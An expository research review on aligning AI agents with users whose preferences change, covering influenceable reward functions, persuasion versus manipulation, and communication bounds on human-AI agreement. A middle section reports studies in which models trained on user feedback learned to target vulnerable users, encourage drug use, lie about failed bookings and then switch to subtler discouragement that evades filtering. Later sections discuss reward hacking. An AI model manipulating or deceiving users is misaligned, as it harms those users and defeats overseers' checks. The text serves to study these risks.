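Some goals never come up in the conversation. When Sikes and Sreedharan had language models name such goals, the models often failed to give a complete and correct answer even after asking questions. Asking did help Gemma find more of the missing goals, counting those it found in answers that were wrong overall. Averaged over the five domains, the share it found rose from 39% to 54%, with an increase in every domain. Qwen's average share fell from 58% to 55%.

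Gemma asked roughly two questions per problem and Qwen roughly four, so the number of questions does not explain the difference. Mistral asked roughly six, and its share in the block-stacking problems rose from 33% to 46%.

Training agents on whole interactions, instead of single replies, might help with hidden and changing goals. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after such training by scoring both versions' next actions in the same situations. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. It also finished the programming task after a mistake 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

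The training therefore mainly improved recovery from errors and persistence late in a task, and its advantage shrank when the agent had few turns. The goals in these tasks never changed, so the results are not direct evidence about changing intent. If the same pattern held there, training would do more to help an agent recover after following an outdated request than to stop it from following one. Recovery would be of little use to the user if the agent had already paid for the wrong flight.

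### Which self should the agent serve?

So far the user has changed her mind for her own reasons. But the coffee robot might also be able to persuade its user to stop caring about the rug. Every later delivery would then be worth 0.81 to her instead of 0.656, and she would sincerely approve of the short route. Assistance games exclude this possibility because they assume that what the user wants is fixed from the start.

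Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put it back in. They add the user's state of mind, θ, to the Markov decision process. It covers anything that affects how she judges what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and mood. The transition function now gives the probability of the next situation and the next state of mind together:

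T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ. If one policy is best under all of these functions, the agent can follow it. If not, somebody has to decide which functions count.

In one example, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't honor both her earlier request and her current one.

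In a second example, an agent chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state of mind | Reward if the agent does nothing | Reward if it shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

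Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the interaction lasts ten steps, without discounting. The total reward depends on which Bob does the judging:

| Whose judgement counts | Never showing them | Always showing them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob at each moment | 100 | 800 |
| Bob at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

If Bob's preferences at each step determine that step's reward, the first step scores −100 and the other nine score 100 each, so the agent turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Influencing him is optimal whenever the interaction lasts more than two steps or, with discounting and no time limit, whenever γ is above 0.55. Even if natural Bob rated the influence at −1,000, it would be optimal in interactions of thirteen steps or more. Using Bob's final preferences to score every step is worse still, because influencing him is then optimal even in an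 interaction of one step.

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble these objectives, at least under simplifying assumptions. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time counts each click as the user makes it, which corresponds to the second row. Training a language model on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to the third. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it, as Leike and colleagues proposed, can correspond to the first.

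The answer in the first row is right for Bob only because he starts in his natural state. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the agent learned his reward function, the agent would keep him one, and would pull him back if he ever changed. Serving the initial self can also make someone miserable. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, even though he gets a reward of −10 per step by his new standards.

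Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives, and each has a drawback:

- **Choose one state of mind and let it judge everything.** Somebody has to make that choice, and the agent may still push the user away from the chosen state, as it does with Derek.
- **Use the states of mind the user would have had without the agent.** This leaves Bob alone but still pushes Derek into poetry.
- **Consider only the next reward.** A news feed would then show clickbait, which pays at once and costs the user's trust later.
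- **Forbid any change in how the user's mind would have developed.** The agent can no longer help her improve on that development, as a tutor or a therapist should.
- **Act only if every possible self would find the result at least as good as inaction.** Among the policies that pass, the agent takes one that no other can improve on for one self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

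The last two objectives are safe because they let the agent do so little. An agent that talks to its user may also be unable to avoid influencing her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people often form preferences while being asked about them. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment described by its survival rate than on the same treatment described by its death rate. An agent that asks its user what she wants therefore helps shape her answer.

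Carroll and colleagues' strongest argument is an example with the same rewards and transitions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and a digital trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she does not want to be nudged, but when she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other agent to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and transitions can do both.

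These tiny examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. They also assume that the agent knows every state of mind the user could reach, and the argument is stronger because the choice is unclear even then. The numbers don't capture how the change happened. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model lets Bob rate what the agent does, but cannot directly express how he feels about moving from one state of mind to another.

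### Learning which users to manipulate

An agent can learn to influence people without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings like those chatbot users give. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which earlier safety training had made almost entirely well behaved in the situations they studied. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the training made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

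| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | No mention of a failed booking | To say it had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The pleasant experience after making it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

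These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour too.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage drug use in those users and to treat the others properly. It could tell them apart by background notes that described some users as gullible or dependent, but the result also held without those descriptions. Paid raters are less exposed to this targeting because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer. A personal agent needs information about its user to help her, and it can use the same information to work out how to manipulate her.

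The model influenced what people want in only some of these cases. The simulated therapy patients already had harmful wishes, and the model learned to approve of those wishes. The model changed people's decisions in the advice setting, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic, and when it talked travellers out of a trip it had failed to book.

Two remedies had mixed results. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of it in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so a developer could become more confident in a model that was still harmful. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking task, however, the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and learned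 to discourage the trip instead, which is harder to notice.

A model's written reasoning would not have been a reliable warning either. When the researchers let one of the trained therapy models reason before replying, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find such users through training, but not how many real people would give ratings like these. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study with real people, in which Wen and colleagues found that training on raters' judgements can teach a model to convince raters of wrong answers. That study did not test whether models single out vulnerable users.

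The vulnerable users may not be a fixed group. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's willingness to go along with a model depended on how it framed its message, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects were still present a week later. If the group does vary, a company could not solve the problem by identifying gullible customers and ignoring their ratings, because a user who gives sound feedback one day may be easy to sway the next.

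### Persuasion or manipulation?

Many of the changes that an agent causes in a user's goal are acceptable. A tourist may stop wanting to take the bus when the agent tells her that the bridges are closed, and model reconciliation depends on her changing her mind for such reasons. If the agent hurried her onto the metro by falsely claiming that tickets were about to run out, most people would call it manipulation. Cases in between are harder to classify, and researchers have proposed several tests for them.

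One test is whether the agent used honest means. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which sets out values for training language models, permits influence only through evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument. This rules out the invented ticket shortage. But an agent could truthfully tell the tourist that the metro is fast without mentioning that it runs beneath the city centre she hoped to see. A test of honesty therefore also has to cover what the agent leaves out.

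Secrecy is another common sign of manipulation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as typical but not essential, because critics have offered counterexamples. An agent can manipulate its user without hiding anything, for instance by openly nagging her until she gives in.

A third test is whether the user would endorse the result. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses the view that people should reach conclusions they would authentically endorse. The endorsement has to be authentic because Bob the conspiracy theorist also wholeheartedly endorses what happened to him. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that an AI system could change its users' views about what counts as manipulation, so their opinion cannot settle whether it manipulated them.

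*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes two other tests of influence: whether it engages a person's capacity for reflective choice, and whose interest it serves. These tests can give different results. For example, a health campaign that frightens people into giving up smoking serves their interests without encouraging much reflection.

Papers disagree about whether an assistant should offer even a plain counterargument. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support their users' control over their own lives, deducts points if an assistant volunteers counterarguments to a value the user has stated. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* counts presenting counterevidence as a sign of respect. Separating facts from values partly reconciles the two, since *HumanAgencyBench* also penalises an assistant that leaves a false statement uncorrected. The coffee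 robot could then tell its user that the rug is washable, but not that she should care less about rugs. The distinction is less useful if she only minds because she thinks the rug will stain, since the fact may then change what she wants.

Kanwal and Tran combine several of these tests. They would accept a change in preferences if it is coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good evidence, bounded against manipulation and empowering. As a definition, this is partly circular, because applying the fourth condition requires already knowing what manipulation is.

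The most practical suggestion is to ask the user beforehand. People have preferences about how their preferences change, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* calls preference-change preferences. Natural Bob would refuse to be shown conspiracy theories, while Diana might ask her trainer on a good day to nudge her on bad ones. Asking beforehand separates the two cases, which Carroll and colleagues' numbers could not do. The user also answers before the agent has influenced them, at least on that subject.

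Earlier consent cannot always determine what the assistant should do, though. Alice may order fast food because she has learned something new about her health, and her assistant should then listen to her. In Carroll and colleagues' version, however, the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Her request sounds the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of what the assistant has told her since her earlier consent.

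Researchers who test for manipulation need to look at how a model influences people as well as what changes as a result. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Before the EU AI Act was passed, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objected that a law that looks only at behaviour could miss a change in preferences that doesn't immediately affect what people do.

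## How much communication does agreement require?

A user whose wishes change has to reach agreement with her agent again and again, so it matters how long each agreement takes. The oldest result on this question is about people. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two honest, rational people cannot "agree to disagree" if two conditions hold:

- They have a common prior, which means that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information.
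- Their current estimates are common knowledge. Each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have seen different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

When the coffee robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to its user minding the rug, it expects the short route to be worth 0.675 to her. She knows that she minds, so she values the route at 0.36. Once she tells the robot this number, it infers that she minds, because she would otherwise have said 0.81, and it changes its estimate to 0.36.

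### A thousand messages

Aumann's theorem leaves open how long such a conversation has to last. Two parties could always tell each other everything they know, but that might take far too long. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that they do not need to. The user announces her estimate, the robot updates and announces its own, and they carry on in turn. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives the result in this form: for a quantity between 0 and 1, the two come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of order

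1/(δε²)

If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 1,000, up to a constant factor. The number of possible states of the world does not appear in the formula.

A short argument shows why. When one party announces an estimate, the other's correction to it has to be zero on average. If corrections tended to go upwards, the speaker could have predicted this and would already have announced a higher number. It follows that

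average of (new estimate)² = average of (old estimate)² + average of (correction)²

where the averages run over everything the common prior allows. As long as the two parties are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message adds at least δε² to the average square. That average can never exceed 1, so the disagreement can survive at most 1/(δε²) messages.

This is a worst case, but Aaronson gives an example in which parties who simply repeat their current estimates come close to it. He also describes another way of exchanging messages that does better in that example.

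Few users could say in numbers what a route is worth to them. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* also covers parties who tell each other only which action they would take, so the user could say "go round". The parties agree after on the order of 1/(εδ) rounds, which is 100 with the same tolerances, regardless of how many separate quantities their beliefs involve.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Two parties who agree in this sense have similar estimates, but both may be wrong. One open question listed in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) is when the estimate they settle on is approximately correct.

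Suppose the user is in either the north room or the south room, and the robot is locked out of one of them. She knows which room she is in, the robot knows which door is locked, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each tells the other how likely the coffee is to reach her, and both say one half. She would have said that from either room, and the robot would have said it whichever door was locked, so neither learns anything. They agree exactly after two messages, but the robot still doesn't know whether it can deliver the coffee. It would have known if she had said "I'm in the north room."

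The estimates may also be too rough to settle which route the robot takes. At a probability of 0.3, it expects 0.675 from crossing the rug and 0.656 from going round. A user might expect 0.64 and 0.70, which are within 0.1 of the robot's estimates, and so prefer going round. Because the robot's estimates are only 0.019 apart, the two would need an ε of about 0.01 to be sure of ranking the routes the same way, which raises the bound from 1,000 messages to 100,000.

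### Starting from different beliefs

A user and a robot have no particular reason to start with a common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops this assumption and allows for more than one objective and more than two parties. His framework has these parts:

- There are M objectives. Each gives a number between 0 and 1 to every state of its task, and no task has more than D states.
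- There are N parties, counting both people and agents, and each has its own prior.
- Each party can tell some states apart and not others, and everyone knows which states each party can tell apart.

The parties agree if, for every objective f and every pair of parties i and k,

P(|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where Eᵢ[f] is the value party i expects, given everything it knows at the end of the conversation.

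Nayebi's procedure takes the objectives one at a time. The parties announce their expected values in turn, and each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have announced something else. They continue until their beliefs are compatible with a single common prior, then adopt that prior and finish as in Aaronson's procedure.

The number of states matters in the search for a common prior. Each surprising announcement lets at least one party tell apart states that it could not tell apart before, which can happen to each party fewer than D times. With N parties, and up to about N messages before a surprise reaches the party it concerns, the search takes a number of messages of order N²D. For all M objectives together, the whole procedure takes a number of order

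MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

For one user, one agent and one objective, the bound is D + 1/(ε²δ²), again up to a constant factor. If the tolerances ε and δ are both 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D, the number of states, soon outweighs it, since ten yes-or-no features give about a thousand states, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion. The bound stays the same if the parties announce only "high", "medium" or "low".

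The proof seems to need one more assumption, though. Suppose neither the user nor the robot has any evidence about whether the hall is clear. The user thinks the probability that it is clear is 0.5, the robot thinks it is 0.9, and each knows the other's estimate. Repeating these estimates rules out no states, so under Bayes' rule neither of them would change their estimate, however many times they exchanged them. Nayebi's argument relies on disagreement always leading to a surprising message, but here no message is surprising. They can still agree if one of them checks the hall or accepts the other's starting beliefs.

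### Is the number of states a real barrier?

An upper bound shows only that one procedure never needs more than a certain number of messages. To find out whether agreement is hard in itself, one needs a lower bound that holds for every procedure. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, the parties have to exchange a number of bits of order at least

MN² log(1/ε)

D no longer appears in the formula. For one objective, two parties and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 13 bits, so this result gives no reason to expect that one user and one agent with a simple objective will need a long conversation.

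Nayebi gets D back by considering a narrower class of procedures, which need at least on the order of

MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits

Here ν is the distance between the priors. For the user and the robot who disagree about the hall, it is |0.5 − 0.9| + |0.5 − 0.1| = 0.8. The parties in this class must first construct a common prior in a particular way, and each bit may change the odds between two states by at most a fixed factor. Nayebi considers this limit realistic because people usually change their minds gradually.

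But the limit on each bit means that no answer can be reliable enough to rule out a state. A user who knows all twenty features of her task could state them in twenty yes-or-no answers, after which both parties would know the state and agree exactly. Even if each answer had a 10% chance of being wrong, the robot could ask every question seven times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, those 140 answers would give it all twenty features with a probability of about 95%. Tulli and colleagues' participants did not make independent errors, so real users might do worse, but the million messages result from the procedure rather than from the twenty features.

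Many goals also have a structure that an agent can learn, which is how AssistanceZero could help build one of a vast number of possible houses without seeing the blueprint.

### Parties that have to estimate

So far, the parties have computed their expected values exactly and instantly. Nayebi also studies parties with limited computing power, who can only evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from their own and each other's priors. To decide what to announce, each party simulates what the others might know and how they would have reacted to every earlier message. The simulations branch at each message, so computing time grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and the bound on that length includes D.

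In Aaronson's own example, two parties with a common prior discuss one objective, with ε and δ both set to a generous 0.5, and want their conversation to look roughly like one between perfect reasoners. The bound on the number of evaluations and samples is then about 10 to the power of 19 trillion, while the universe contains an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms. Aaronson's formula gives 8 messages for perfect reasoners with the same tolerances. Nearly all of the work therefore comes from imitating perfect reasoning by brute force, which no user or working assistant attempts.

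The messages in this version also contain random errors. The proof works if the probability of an error falls steadily as its size increases, but fails if all errors up to some size are equally likely.

Such procedures also have a lower bound. If two priors differ only about a very rare state, a party has to draw many samples before seeing that state even once. Nayebi constructs a case in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with D, and concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and limited samples.

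That claim is stronger than the proof supports. Two priors that differ this little give almost the same expected value to any objective between 0 and 1, so parties with the same evidence would meet his criterion without exchanging any messages. They need the samples only because the procedure looks for an exact common prior. An agent that has overlooked a rare state will also not necessarily exploit it, just as a hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking.

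However, the example exposes a weakness in the criterion. If the robot ruins a laptop on one delivery in 10,000, this lowers the expected value of a delivery by at most 0.0001, so the user and the robot can agree to within 0.1 without considering laptops at all. Nayebi addresses this well by recommending that developers concentrate on the situations where a mistake would be dangerous, set separate tolerances for them and search for failures there, instead of spreading their effort evenly over all states.

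### More objectives

Nayebi's most emphasized conclusion is that nobody can feasibly encode "all human values" in an agent. His general lower bound grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so the bound for a hundred objectives is a hundred times as many bits as for one. Computer scientists would not normally call that infeasible unless the number of objectives were itself astronomical, for instance if the user had a separate objective for every state of the world. The theorem does not show that human values are like this. Someone who wants the rug kept clean probably feels the same about the stair carpet, and an agent that knows this needs fewer bits.

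The upper bound grows faster, with the cube of M in its second part. If the chance of failing on any objective must stay below δ, each objective can have only a δ/M chance of failure, and smaller tolerances require more messages.

Nayebi describes his results as grounds for "cautious optimism". He thinks agreement is feasible if people keep the number of objectives small and make use of the structure of the task. In a talk in June 2026, he suggested that developers could either choose a short list of objectives for each setting, such as a coding agent, or rely on a few values that almost everyone shares. His main example is corrigibility, which means that an agent accepts correction and does not resist it or manipulate people to avoid it. He would rank such values above the reward for the task. The user could then still stop the robot at the rug, but she would have to tell it that she minds.

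He also answers the objection that neither people nor AI systems reason like ideal Bayesians. He argues that ideal parties are the best case, so whatever is hard for them will be at least as hard for everyone else. This is a fair defence of the lower bounds if real parties are trying to reach the same kind of agreement, but often they are not. For example, a user needs the robot to take a route she accepts, but she doesn't need to agree with it on the expected value of every objective.

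### More users

N is 2 when the robot serves one person and 5 when it serves a household of four. The part of the upper bound that contains D then grows about sixfold, because N² rises from 4 to 25. The other part contains N⁷, which grows about 610-fold, from 128 to 78,125.

The lower bound also contains N², but the real minimum may grow more slowly. In an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) derives N² by adding a separate cost for every pair of parties, but one message to the whole household can inform several pairs at once.

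A larger problem is that the members of a household may want different things. Suppose Ann wants the rug spared and Ben only wants his coffee quickly, and the robot brings both cups on the same trip. The value of the route to Ann is one objective, and its value to Ben is another. All three parties can agree exactly on the numbers:

| Route | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | Average | Average if Ben counts double |
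|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.585 | 0.660 |
| Round it | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The robot goes round if the two count equally and crosses if Ben counts double. Agreement in Nayebi's sense is complete in both cases, but his framework does not determine the weights. Further messages would not help, because nobody is mistaken about anything.

*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no system trained on human feedback can closely represent diverse values, remain feasible to compute, and stay robust to attacks and unfamiliar situations all at the same time. It adds that making a system more robust often amplifies the biases of the majority. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices weighs Ann against Ben, but the weights depend on which of them supplied more of the choices.
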